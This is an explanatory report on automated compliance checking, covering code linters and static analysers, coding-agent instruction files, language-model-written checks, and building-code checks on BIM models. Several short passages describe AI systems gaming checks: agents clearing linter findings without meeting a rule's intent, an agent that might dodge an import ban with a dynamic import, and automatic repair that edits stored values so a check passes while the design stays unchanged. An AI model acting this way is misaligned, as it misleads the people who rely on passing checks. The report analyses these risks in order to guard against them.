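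Suppose a program contains 20 violations. A sound tool reports all 20 and 380 false positives, while an unsound tool reports 12 and 3 false positives. If each finding takes five minutes to read, the first report takes 33 hours and the second takes 75 minutes. For flight-control software, finding the other eight violations is well worth 33 hours. Developers of an ordinary web service would probably give up on the long report early, and might fix fewer than 12 violations.

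Modern programming languages make soundness especially hard to achieve in practice. A Python program can assemble the name of a function as text and then call it. A sound analyser would have to treat the call as if it might do almost anything, and so would report possible violations throughout the program. Everyday tools usually treat such a call as if it does nothing relevant. Many tools that their makers describe as sound also exclude some language features of this kind, so a buyer should ask what assumptions the guarantee depends on.

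There is also a case for accepting more false positives. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that enforces a project's written instructions on AI coding agents and interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", a program for installing JavaScript libraries, the tool blocks three rival programs throughout the project, even if the author meant it for only one folder. Sharma argues that a person can override a false positive, but a false negative may go unnoticed when an agent works unsupervised. This argument is weaker if false positives are so common that people override findings without reading them.

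### One custom rule from wording to code

The company behind the payment service wants a rule of its own, "the data layer must not import from the web layer". The web layer, in the folder `app/web`, handles requests from browsers, and the data layer, in `app/data`, reads and writes the database. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026), which applies such rules to automatic bug repair, mentions isolation, ownership and testability among the reasons for banning an import. This company wants the ban because the job that sends out statements every night runs when no web request is in progress, so it must be able to use the data layer without the web layer.

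The sentence leaves some things open. The company decides that the rule covers production code but not tests, and direct imports only. (To catch a data file that imports a shared file that in turn imports the web layer, the check would have to search for longer chains.) The check builds a graph with an arrow from each file to every file it imports, and then looks for forbidden arrows:

```
for each production file F:
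    for each import statement in F:
        T = the file that the import refers to
        if T cannot be found:
            report "unresolved import" with F and the line
        else:
            add an arrow from F to T

for each arrow from F to T:
    if F is in app/data and T is in app/web:
        report F, the line and T
```

Libraries from outside the project need a list of their own, or each of them will appear as unresolved.

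A true finding might be this line in `app/data/orders.py`:

```python
from app.web.session import current_user
```

The file uses `current_user` to look up that person's orders. The nightly job has no current user, so the lookup would fail. Having the caller supply the customer's number would fix this.

The check would also report this import:

```python
if TYPE_CHECKING:
    from app.web.forms import OrderForm
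```

Python skips the import at runtime, and only type-checking tools read it. The nightly job works normally, so for this company the finding is a false positive. If the rule were meant to let the web team change its forms without consulting anyone, the same finding would be correct, because changing the form could break the type check in the data layer. The company has to decide from the rule's purpose whether such imports count as violations, and write that decision into the check.

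A dynamic import gets past the check altogether:

```python
session = importlib.import_module("app." + folder + ".session")
```

This code has no import statement, and the value of `folder` might come from a settings file, so even data-flow analysis may not determine it. A simpler solution is to forbid `import_module` in the data layer and approve any exceptions individually.

These problems also occur in real projects. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected 184 such rules that developers had written for coding agents in 115 open-source projects. A language model translated the rules into a structured form, a person reviewed the translations, and an ordinary program checked the imports. The program flagged 51 rules as already broken when developers wrote them, but human review confirmed only 33. In most of the other 18 cases, the check did not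 match the rule's meaning, often because of a type-only import or an exception recorded in the linter's settings. Reviewers also examined 40 rules that the program had found intact and discovered that it had missed a violation in five of them. The study did not count dynamic imports as violations, so a stricter reading of the rules would probably find more.

### Choosing the settings

Most linters come with a default set of rules, which reflects what the toolmaker thinks users want. Matching the settings to a particular standard takes more work. Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Manual?*, spent 120 hours comparing the 68 clauses of Google's Java style guide with the settings of Checkstyle, a Java linter. They found no matching setting for 19 clauses. Among the other 49 clauses, 42 needed options as well as a rule name, and 13 needed several rules.

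Choosing rules carefully works better than turning on every available one. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) checked the coding-agent settings of 2,660 projects for security and formatting problems. With 31 rules, the scanner flagged 25.5% of the projects. Keeping only the six rules with the best-supported findings reduced this to 18.9%. Correcting one mistaken rule and reviewing the findings in context reduced it to 17.9%, so the choice of rules made far more difference than the later correction and review.

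Each rule also has a severity. Typically an "error" fails the build, the automatic process that compiles and tests the program, while a "warning" only appears in a report. A rule should fail the build only if its violations matter and its findings are nearly always right. Sharma's tool can similarly block an agent that breaks an exact rule, but it only warns when a language model flags code as violating a design principle. Some important rules, like the one about database commands, produce many false positives. For these, the project can require a named person to review each finding before anyone merges the code.

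When a project adopts a check late, its existing code may already break the rule. If the most complex function in a program scores 34, a limit of 10 will fail the build. The team can start at 34 and lower the limit as it simplifies the code. Import rules need a similar allowance for old violations. When Ghimire and Damian ran their program on the projects' latest code, it reported 906 forbidden imports. They also ran it on 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched the code covered by the rules. It flagged only 30 as adding a violation, and people confirmed 14 of those. Failing builds only for new forbidden imports would have interrupted work 30 times, whereas failing them for old ones too would have stopped work in many of these projects.

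*Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026) describes how ArchUnit stores a list of existing violations and removes each one when somebody repairs it. Dependency-cruiser has a mode in which the list can shrink but not grow. Checking against such a list is safer than analysing only the files that changed. If a programmer deletes a filter from one function, unchanged code elsewhere that relied on it becomes unsafe. The tool should therefore analyse the whole program and report only new violations.

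### Which findings developers act on

Coverity, a company that grew out of research at Stanford, sold one of the first widely used commercial analysers for C and C++. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) reports that users tended to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its findings were false positives. Users who expected mistakes also dismissed complicated bugs as false positives, which made them trust the tool even less. The company aimed to keep false positives below 20% for its established checks, and usually put avoiding false positives ahead of finding more bugs.

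*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a week in 2009 when engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a Java analyser. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but too minor to fix. Google later used the term "effective false positive" for any finding that a developer sees but does not act on, whether or not the tool was right. For a check to appear during code review, fewer than 10% of its findings could be effective false positives.

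Timing also made a large difference. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar pattern. Developers fixed almost nothing when an analyser ran overnight and produced a list of bugs, but they fixed about 70% of the findings when the same analyser commented on changes under review. A programmer still working on the code remembers how it works and can fix it without starting a new task.

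These are companies' accounts of their own tools, but they agree closely. Google's measure has a weakness if the purpose is to enforce a standard. Developers may ignore a finding because it is unimportant or inconvenient, and the measure counts both cases against the tool.

Rules about a program's structure seem to get less attention. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which more than half of the detected violations remained four months later. The architects had often changed the description of the intended design instead of the code, which is reasonable if the design is out of date but also removes the finding without fixing the code.

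### Linter or instruction file

Many projects now give coding agents a text file of instructions, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular projects and found such files in 26.3% of them. About three quarters of the projects with these files included rules on code conventions and quality. This figure is rough because a language model sorted the rules by subject and agreed with a human reviewer only about half the time. A rule about naming functions, for example, can go in the instruction file, the linter's settings, or both.

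dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, call it "lint leakage" when an instruction file repeats rules that a linter or other tool already checks. They used a language model to look for it in the files of 100 popular projects. The model flagged 62 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 58. In Google's adk-python project, for instance, the file told agents to indent by two spaces and keep lines to 80 characters. The objection is that such rules take up space in the text that the model has to process and may distract it from instructions that no tool can enforce. dos Santos and colleagues took this argument from practitioners' articles and did not test whether agents work better without the extra rules.

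They also gave the model only the instruction file, without the project's linter settings. The 58 files therefore contain rules that a linter could check, but some of the projects may not have turned those checks on. In such a project, deleting the line about indentation would remove the rule. Before deleting such a line, a maintainer should break the rule on purpose and make sure the linter reports it.

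An instruction alone is a weak way to enforce a rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in the configuration file confirms that the agent followed the instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with 6,541 commits by coding agents. Agents complied more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

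Sharma tested adding automatic checks on 300 bug-fixing tasks in Python projects. With only the instruction file, 67.0% of the agent's final changes were free of findings. When the agent also received findings from the checks and could correct its work, the figure rose to 88.3%. The same checks produced the feedback and the score, so this is good evidence that agents clear findings but weaker evidence that they follow the intent behind the rules. When the feedback came from a language model's review instead, only 50.3% of the final changes were free of findings, fewer than with no feedback.

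A rule that a program can check reliably should therefore go into the linter, and the instruction file should tell the agent to run it. The file should also include what the linter can't express, such as the reason for a rule. For the layering rule, it could say that the nightly job has to work without the web layer, which might stop an agent from replacing a forbidden import with a dynamic one. Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions give no reason.

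Known exceptions belong in the file too. One project in Ghimire and Damian's study told agents not to import a library in business code, although that code already imported it in 107 places. An agent that reads both the rule and the code gets conflicting guidance. Another project explained that it was gradually removing a library, so its agents could tell not to copy the old imports.

### Checks written by language models

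Writing a custom check takes specialist knowledge, so several groups have used language models to do it. The model is needed only once, to write the check, which is then an ordinary program that a person can read and correct.

The 2026 studies start from different material. Zhang and colleagues had a model choose Checkstyle settings for each clause of a style guide. Sharma's system turned the instructions for 12 projects into 788 checks. Fakorede and colleagues asked models to write 113 Android Lint checks from short descriptions like the one for SecureRandom. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 security fixes and asked for checks that would find similar flaws.

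| Study | Model's starting point | Best result | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Clause of a style guide | Right settings and values for 72% of clauses | Comparison with settings chosen by experts |
| Sharma | Instruction file | 83% of sampled findings correct | People judged 384 findings |
| Fakorede and colleagues | Description of a rule | 85% of checks passed | Tests written for the original checks |
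| He and colleagues | Code before and after a security fix | 45% of checks passed | Runs on flawed and fixed code, a scan for false positives, and review by a model |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better. Earlier systems often needed more than a description. KNighter, from 2025, for example, writes checks from past bug fixes. When He and colleagues ran it with a 2026 model on 61 tasks from the Linux kernel, it produced valid checks for 41 of them.

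A check that looks finished may still miss violations. In Fakorede and colleagues' study, 87% of the checks that compiled but failed their tests had missed something they should have reported. Sharma's 83% does not measure missed violations, because people judged only the findings the checks produced.

Results also depend on how strictly the checks are tested. In *CheckerBench*, an average of 74% of attempts produced a check that could tell the flawed code from the fixed code, but only 32% also met the other requirements, such as capturing the general flaw and avoiding too many false positives. In some failures, the agent planned to trace the program's possible execution paths but wrote a simple syntax-tree pattern that ignored the conditions on which the flaw depended. Fakorede and colleagues' 85% may be somewhat inflated. The models never saw the tests, but they received the failure messages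 and could try again up to four times, so some checks may fit those tests better than they fit the rule.

The models' success depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Fakorede and colleagues excluded 35 checks from their main set, many because the description left out something that the tests required. The models succeeded on these only 12% of the time. One description, for example, referred to an outside document for its naming rules without stating them. Many standards do the same, so the first two or three hours on a custom check may be best spent rewriting the clause.

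Agreement between two programs is not enough to validate a check. Kapner and colleagues wrote a separate program to verify their scanner's findings, but both programs misread the same permission setting, which produced 62 false findings. The researchers discovered the error only when they consulted the documentation. A better test is to run the check on examples whose answers people have already agreed on. For the layering rule, the company could use the session import, which the check must report, and the type-only import, which it must ignore. It should withhold a few more examples from the model, including an import through a shortened name and one inside a function, and test the check on them only when it is finished.

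## How building designs are checked against building codes

A checker can tell whether a door is wide enough by measuring it in the building model. Rice's theorem doesn't limit such checks, because a building model doesn't run like a program. But the model may lack the measurement that a clause refers to, and many clauses concern shapes that nobody has drawn, such as the space a wheelchair needs to turn round.

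### What a building model contains

When an architect places a door in a wall in BIM software such as Autodesk Revit, the software records the door's type, size and position. The architect then exports the model as an IFC file for engineers and officials who use other programs.

Each object in the file has a class, such as IfcDoor for a door or IfcSpace for a room, along with a unique identifier and usually a shape. It can also have properties, which are named values such as a fire rating. IFC defines standard sets of properties, but a company can add others under any name. The file also records relationships between objects, for example that a door fills an opening, the opening cuts through a wall, and the wall bounds a room.

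A program that checks toilet doors needs these relationships to find each toilet's door. Exported files often lack some of them. People may not notice this on screen, because a viewer needs only the shapes to show a complete building.

### From a clause to a report

Most work in this field follows four stages that Charles Eastman and colleagues set out in 2009. As Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann (2026), in *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions*, summarise them, somebody interprets the rule, prepares the model, executes the check and reports the results. An invented clause can go through all four:

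"Doors on an accessible route that lead to a public room or a toilet shall have a clear width of at least 850 mm, except doors that only maintenance staff use."

For the first stage, Eilif Hjelseth and Nick Nisbet proposed a method in 2011 called RASE, after the four labels it attaches to phrases in the text: requirement, applicability, selection and exception.

| Label | Phrases in the clause | How they count |
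|---|---|---|
| Applicability (A) | "Doors"; "on an accessible route" | Both must be true |
| Selection (S) | "a public room"; "a toilet" | Either is enough |
| Exception (E) | "only maintenance staff use" | Removes the door from the rule |
| Requirement (R) | "a clear width of at least 850 mm" | The door must meet it |

A door breaks the clause when the rule covers it and it fails the requirement:

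violation = A and S and (not E) and (not R)

The labels stay attached to the code's wording, so an official who can't program can still compare the rule with the original. But the labels don't define the words, so somebody has to establish that "clear width" means the gap between the stop and the open door, and decide which corridors belong to the accessible route. Fuchs and colleagues add that representations like this are difficult to write and often fail to capture the full complexity of a regulation.

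The second stage, preparing the model, takes more work than its name suggests. Suppose door 17 leads from the main corridor to a toilet. The model stores an overall width of 900 mm and no clear width. The frame and the leaf (the part of the door that moves) take up 60 mm of the opening, a figure that may come from the manufacturer or from a detailed drawing of the door. The program can then calculate what the clause asks about:

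clear width = 900 − 60 = 840 mm

The checking program must recognize that a room is a toilet whether the architect named it "WC 2" or "Washroom". Researchers call this kind of step semantic enrichment, which means deriving information that the building model contains only implicitly or not at all.

The third stage is then a single comparison. A naive check uses the stored width, and a correct one uses the calculated width:

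naive: 900 ≥ 850, so the door passes

correct: 840 ≥ 850 is false, so the door fails

The naive check will pass every door between 850 and 909 mm wide overall, although none of them meets the clause. Raising its threshold to 910 mm would fix this as long as every door loses exactly 60 mm. If the architect switches to a thicker door that loses 75 mm, a 910 mm door will pass with a clear width of only 835 mm.

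The last stage is the report. If it gave only "Door 17: fail", the architect wouldn't know why a 900 mm door failed a rule that requires 850 mm, so it should also give the clause, both widths and the source of the 60 mm deducted from the door's width. Many tools export their findings in the BIM Collaboration Format, which attaches each finding to the identifiers of the objects involved, so the architect can go straight to the door in the design software.

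A good report also counts the doors the program left out. If the program doesn't recognise a room labelled "Washroom" as a toilet, it never checks that room's door, and the door won't appear in the list of failures. A line such as "214 doors in the model, 96 checked, 118 outside the rule" at least lets a reviewer ask about the 118.

### When the width is missing or wrong

If a door has no stored width, a program that treats the missing width as zero will fail it, while one that skips doors without a width will pass it. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) describes a recent system by Iversen and Huang, tested on 130 clauses of Norway's building regulations. The system does not distinguish missing data from a violation. For an authority, reporting missing data as a violation is safer than passing the door, but an architect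 who trusts the report might widen a door that was already wide enough.

It is better to look for gaps before applying any building rule. The Information Delivery Specification, or IDS, is a buildingSMART standard for stating what information a model must contain, in a file that a program can read. Each entry has two parts. For the door, these could be:

- Applies to: every object of the class IfcDoor
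- Must have: an overall width greater than zero

A program compares the IDS file with the model and lists every door without a width. But an IDS can only check whether information is present, what type it is and whether its value is allowed. It can't subtract 60 from 900 or measure the door's shape. An authority could use an IDS to require an overall width of at least 850 mm, but that would repeat the naive check in an official format.

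The authority could instead require the architect to enter a clear width for every door. Fuchs and colleagues point out that detailed information requirements shift the burden onto the person making the model. If a building has 300 doors, that person must look up 300 widths, and may be tempted to enter 850 for every door instead.

Wrong values are harder to catch than missing ones. Suppose the designer of door 17 types 950 mm as the overall width, but the door's shape in the model is still 900 mm wide. The three kinds of check then give different results:

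| Data for door 17 | IDS requiring a width | Naive check | Check that measures the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mm stored | Pass | Pass | Fail (840 mm clear) |
| No width stored | Fail | Depends on the program | Fail (840 mm clear) |
| 950 mm stored, 900 mm drawn | Pass | Pass | Fail, with a mismatch to report |

Some models show a door as little more than a rectangle in the wall, with no frame or leaf to measure. The program then has to assume a dimension, such as 60 mm, or report that it can't determine one.

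Fuchs and colleagues found both kinds of problem in real models. A check on floor slab thickness failed because one model stored the value under the German name "Dicke". In another case, a standard property gave the height of a stair's risers (the vertical part of each step) as 0.55 m, while a second value in the model gave the maximum riser height as a much more plausible 0.18 m.

### Four classes of rule

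In 2015, Wawan Solihin and Charles Eastman sorted building rules by what a program needs in order to check them. The first three examples below are based on rules that Fuchs and colleagues tested, and the fourth is invented.

| Class | What the check needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values stored in the model | Each stair riser is 100 to 180 mm high |
| 2 | Values derived from the stored data | A room of 50 m² or more has at least two doors |
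| 3 | New geometry or other structures made for the check | A circle 1,525 mm across, for turning a wheelchair, fits in the room |
| 4 | Proof that a solution exists | The owner can replace the boiler without demolishing a wall |

For the second rule, the program calculates the room's area and follows relationships in the model to count its doors. For the third, it has to construct a circle that isn't in the model and try to fit it between the walls and the furniture. The boiler rule sets no dimension. A program can prove compliance by finding one route the boiler fits through, but failing to find one proves little unless the program has tried every way of tilting and turning the boiler. Requirements like this are common in objective-based codes, and engineers often prove compliance with a written argument.

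A rule's class depends on the building model as well as on the clause. The rule for door 17 is in class 1 if the model gives a reliable clear width for every door, class 2 if the program has to subtract the frame and the leaf, and effectively class 3 if it has to open the door to 90 degrees and measure the gap. Any estimate of how much of a building code a machine can check therefore depends on an assumption about how well architects will fill in their models.

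### Rules written by language models

Solibri, one of the most widely used model checkers, lets users change the numbers in its rule templates, but they have to program a rule in Java if no template fits it. Researchers have tried using language models to write rules, as they have for linters.

Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, had large language models write checking scripts for Revit and tried them on a house and an office building. A person still had to run the scripts in Revit and correct errors. Fuchs and colleagues note that the method needed hints for particular rules and that such scripts have generally not worked on other buildings.

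Fuchs and colleagues tried to produce checks that do transfer. They used 12 building models, divided into three groups of four, and 16 rules from classes 1 to 3. For each rule, an agent received its text and the correct answers for the first group, then wrote a Python program that it could test and revise in up to 15 rounds. The program then ran on the second group, and another language model diagnosed its errors and gave the agent general hints. This second model was told not to reveal the answers, partly so that the agent couldn't write the identifiers of the faulty doors into its program. After at most two more attempts, the best version ran on the last four buildings, which the agent had never seen.

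The main measure was F1, which counts false positives and missed violations equally:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false positives + missed)

A perfect program scores 1. The average was 0.55 on the first group of buildings and 0.40 on the unseen ones. Class 2 rules did best on the unseen buildings, with 0.57, ahead of class 1 with 0.38 and class 3 with 0.21. The averages hide large differences between rules:

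| Rule | Class | Violations in unseen buildings | Found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slab thickness | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Riser height | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Doors and windows on the same floor as their wall | 2 | 18 | 18 | 1.00 |
| Two doors in large rooms | 2 | 25 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Wheelchair turning circle | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Clear space in front of doors | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0.00 |

The riser check caught every violation but also flagged seven steps or stairs that were fine. The check on large rooms raised only one false positive but missed 21 of 25 violations, because it relied on relationships between rooms and doors that some models lacked. An authority could work with the riser check, though staff would spend time ruling out false positives, but the large-room check would let most of the faulty rooms through. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, so anyone buying such a check needs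 both counts.

Fuchs and colleagues take the turning circle result as a sign that geometry itself is not the barrier, since fitting a circle into a room requires few assumptions about how somebody built the model. They may be right, but the perfect score is based on two violations, and in the second group of buildings the same check found only one of 22. The check for doors and windows is more convincing evidence because it made no errors in any of the three groups.

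All these scores measure agreement with Solibri, whose results served as the correct answers. Solibri sometimes combines several requirements in one rule. For example, its check for objects wrongly placed inside a room also reports rooms that don't properly touch the floor beneath them. An agent that programmed the rule exactly as stated would lose points for missing those rooms. If Solibri implements a clause incorrectly, a new check with a perfect score contains the same error.

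Alnuzha and Bloch's Revit add-in is meant for designers who want to add rules while they work. It stores each rule and its program code in a knowledge graph, a database that links rules to the building elements and regulations they concern. When the designer types a request, a language model looks for a matching rule. If it finds one, the add-in runs the stored code. Otherwise, the model writes new code, which the add-in stores if the designer approves the results.

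In the first experiment, the graph held six rules, and the researchers phrased a request for each in five ways. The model chose the right rule all 30 times. The stored code also gave correct results, including for a window rule that 134 of 182 windows failed. The model's choices are good evidence that a language model can find the right rule in a short list, but a national building code has thousands of clauses, many of them similar.

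The second experiment asked for four new rules, five times each:

| New rule | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Ratio of a beam's span to its depth | 5 of 5 |
| Minimum door width | 5 of 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outwards | 3 of 5 |
| Bathroom doors don't hit furniture or fixtures | 1 of 5 |

In total, 14 of 20 cases succeeded, or 70%. In five of the six failures, the program ran normally but gave wrong answers. The add-in sends error messages back to the model so it can fix code that won't compile, but only a person who knows the building will notice that a program has flagged the wrong doors.

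Two of the successes also have problems. The door rule required "a minimum width of 32 inches", and the programs compared each door's stored width with 32. This met the request, but it is the naive check from door 17. In the test for the bathroom door rule, every bathroom door in the building already opened outwards, so a program that passed every door without checking it would also have counted as correct.

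Alnuzha and Bloch ran the successful rules again on a second building, and the results matched a manual check. They also recommend putting deliberate violations into a test model to see whether a new rule detects them, which is probably the best protection for someone who can't read the code. The approval step is still a weak point when the check is used to decide whether to accept the work, because the designer approves new rules and can change a stored rule's threshold before running it. An outside reviewer would therefore need to see the code and the settings as well as the result.

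A language model can also pass the question to a program written by experts. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automatic Building Code Review* with COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's software for checking buildings against energy codes. As an example, they asked how much lighting power the energy standard ASHRAE 90.1-2022 allows in a bank of 500 square metres. The correct answer is 3,019 watts. Language models that searched the text of the standard and answered for themselves gave answers from 3,019 to 7,585 watts, and a designer who relied on the highest could have installed two and a half times the permitted lighting power. Some of the models had used a table from an appendix meant for a different calculation. An agent that sent the question to COMcheck consistently got the correct answer.

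This was a single question, so it doesn't show how often either method goes wrong. COMcheck can check only the clauses its developers have programmed, and the agent still has to give it the right inputs. Wan and colleagues note that where the American edition of the standard has a limit of 25,000 square feet, the metric edition has 2,300 square metres, which is slightly less. A building of 2,310 square metres is above the metric limit, but an agent that converts its area to square feet will put it below the American one.

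Language models have improved since these experiments. Newer ones would probably write better geometry code and may also interpret "Dicke" as thickness. But even a better model can't find out from the file who will use a door if the architect never recorded it.

### What authorities check automatically

Singapore has one of the most developed systems. Architects and engineers there submit building models through CORENET X, the government's portal for construction approvals. CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes a tool with three kinds of check:

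| Check | What it looks for | Examples of problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFC schema | Whether the file is usable | Corrupted file, outdated version of IFC |
| Quality | Whether the information is complete and consistent | Missing properties, models that don't line up |
| Regulatory compliance | Whether the design meets selected rules | Too little headroom, bicycle parking spaces that are too small |

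According to CORENET X's *About Submission Portal*, the Model Checker currently covers only the quality check, and checks against regulations will be added in stages. For now, the software mainly tests whether officials have the information they need, and the officials apply the regulations themselves. The planned compliance check will cover only selected clauses, and architects and engineers will still have to confirm that the design complies.

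In 2020 Singapore's national water agency, PUB, was already offering an automated service that checked IFC models against its code of practice before formal submission and aimed to return results within 24 hours (PUB, 2020). Starting with data quality in the new system looks sensible. CORENET X's *Essential Points for Model Quality* lists missing components, wrong IFC classes and incomplete property sets among the common faults in submitted models, and explains that these often lead to failed checks, corrections and delays.

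Good models also cost money. Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) says in *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures* that the costs of having to use CORENET X may exceed the benefits for small projects, which often involve small firms. It is therefore adjusting the mandate from October 2026.

After the fires of January 2025, LA County (2025) announced a pilot of eCheck, a tool from the company Archistar that uses AI to check plans for fire-damaged single-family homes against zoning rules. City of Los Angeles' *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding* describes the city's own test for homes in Pacific Palisades, a voluntary check against building and zoning rules before the owner formally applies. The tool reads uploaded plans, so a family rebuilding a house doesn't have to commission a model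 that meets a national data standard.

In January, the building checks covered items such as smoke alarms, room sizes, stairways and attic ventilation, according to workshop slides from LA County (2026). They did not cover structural plans and calculations, California's energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, so a house with a roof beam that is too weak could get a clean report. A later version of the slides still describes the tool as a pilot for fire rebuilds only, and the county's planners stress the need for human review. Officials also continue to decide requests for a variance, which is permission to depart from a rule.

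According to LA County's recovery site, applicants may wait up to ten business days for the report, which they then attach to the permit application. This is slow for an automated check, but the wait makes it impractical to clear findings by changing and resubmitting a design through trial and error.

In 2019, Estonia commissioned a prototype for checking building models as part of its permit process. Finland's Building Act, in force since January 2025, provides for permit designs to be submitted as building models or other machine-readable data. This makes automated checks easier to introduce, but it doesn't determine which clauses a program will check or who is responsible for the result.

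Published results from live systems are mostly about speed. Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* quotes customers who report a 54% reduction in the time to process a plan and savings of roughly half in zoning review. These testimonials appear on a sales page and don't include the number of plans or the method of comparison. LA County's public dashboard shows how many people have registered and how many plans they have submitted, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

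The Seattle DJC newspaper article *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that a new AI tool was 87% accurate in finding missing items in applications and 92% accurate in assessing whether designs complied. These figures are difficult to use on their own, because if designs typically violated 8 of every 100 requirements, a program that approved everything would also be 92% accurate. Authorities are still going ahead with such tools. Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* (2026) reports that Everett, a city north of Seattle, is extending its pilot in the hope of reducing delays.

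### Changing the data instead of the design

A designer could pass the naive check by typing 950 into the width field for door 17 without widening the door. Some designers may do this, but there is little good public evidence about it. The faults that Fuchs and colleagues found, and those that the Singapore authorities list, seem to come from poor modelling, inconsistent naming and careless exports. A mistake and a deliberate false entry can leave the same number in the file, so even a large collection of faulty models wouldn't show how many designers had cheated. In Los Angeles and Singapore, officials also still review the design, so designers have less to gain from entering false values.

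The closest good evidence concerns energy ratings for existing homes. In 2018 the economists Collins and Curtis reported that Irish homes cluster just on the better side of the thresholds between ratings. Assessors may be choosing favourable inputs when a home is close to a threshold. But some owners probably buy just enough insulation to reach the next rating, which is what the scheme is meant to encourage. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from the clustering alone.

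Energy checks on new designs are similarly vulnerable to wrong entries, because the software usually has to accept what the applicant enters. The lighting allowance for the bank depends on its floor area. If the applicant enters 550 square metres for a bank of 500, the allowance rises by 10%, from 3,019 to about 3,321 watts. COMcheck will calculate the new figure correctly, and only someone who compares the area with the drawings will find the error.

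Automatic repair could also make a model pass a check without fixing the design, even if nobody intends to deceive. Alnuzha and Bloch describe a 2025 system by Feng and colleagues that finds values in an IFC model that break a rule and has a language model write code to correct them. If such a program changes the width of door 17 from 900 to 910 mm and also updates the door's shape, the design has changed, and somebody can check whether the wall has room for the larger door. If it changes only the stored number, the check no longer reports a problem, but the builder may still install the narrow door.

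An authority or client can make this harder by calculating values from the shape wherever possible and reporting any stored value that disagrees. It can also compare the first model submitted with the one that passed, and ask about changes such as a door whose stored width grew by 50 mm while the opening in the wall stayed the same size. For values that can't be calculated from the shape, such as the thermal resistance of insulation, a reviewer can pick a few at random and ask for the manufacturer's data sheets.

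## Measuring how far a pass means the standard's purpose is met

Anyone who relies on a pass needs to know how often the check is wrong and whether work that meets the clause also achieves the clause's purpose.

### Error rates and an example with 1,000 places

A place is anything a rule applies to, such as a function, a picture or a door. In the formulas below, "found" is the number of violations the check reports, "missed" is the number it doesn't report, and "cleared places" are those without a finding.

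precision = found / (found + false positives)

recall = found / (found + missed)

share of violations among cleared places = missed / cleared places

Precision matters most to the person who has to read the findings, but someone who accepts work because it passed should care more about the other two measures.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 places in a building model or a program violate a clause. A check has a recall of 80% and wrongly reports 2% of the compliant places.

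| | Reported | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Compliant places | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The precision is 40/59, or 68%. Of the 941 places the check cleared, 10 (1.1%) are violations, compared with 5% of all places before the check. That is a useful improvement, but if the contractor repairs all 40 real violations the check found and the next report is clean, the work still contains the 10 violations it missed.

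Now suppose the contractor repairs only 20 of the 40 and silences the other 20, along with the 19 false positives. The next report shows no findings, just as it would after honest repairs, while 30 violations remain. In general:

violations left = violations at the start × (1 − recall × share of real findings repaired)

Here that is 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 30. Neither the recall nor the share repaired appears in an ordinary report.

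The results also depend on how common violations were to begin with. The same check, with the same recall and the same 2% error rate on compliant places, gives very different figures on better or worse work:

| Violations per 1,000 places | Precision | Violations among cleared places |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 68% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 17% |

A vendor may be able to advertise 98% precision only because it tested the tool on work with a great many violations. In the last row, one in six of the places the tool cleared is a violation.

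Recall is harder to measure than precision because somebody has to look for violations that the check didn't report. A reviewer can examine a random sample of the places the check cleared. If the reviewer examines n places and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence). After 100 clean places the limit is 3%, which would allow for 28 violations among the 941. Planting known violations takes less time, but the result depends on how closely they resemble accidental ones.

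### What accessibility tools find

The UK's Government Digital Service measured recall by planting violations. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes a test of ten tools on a page built with 143 accessibility barriers. All ten missed the same 42 barriers, including links distinguished from the surrounding text only by colour. At least one tool found each of the other barriers (71%), but no single tool came close to that share. The project's later results table, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare*, covers 13 tools and 142 barriers. The best tool found 40% and the worst found 13%. Including barriers that a tool flagged for a human check raises the best result to 50%.

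The percentages depend heavily on which barriers the team chose to plant. It deliberately included some that it expected tools to miss, which lowers the scores. But Steve Green objected in a comment on the 2017 post that the page had no date pickers, tabbed interfaces or similar components, which cause many serious failures and are handled poorly by tools. The tools have also changed since then.

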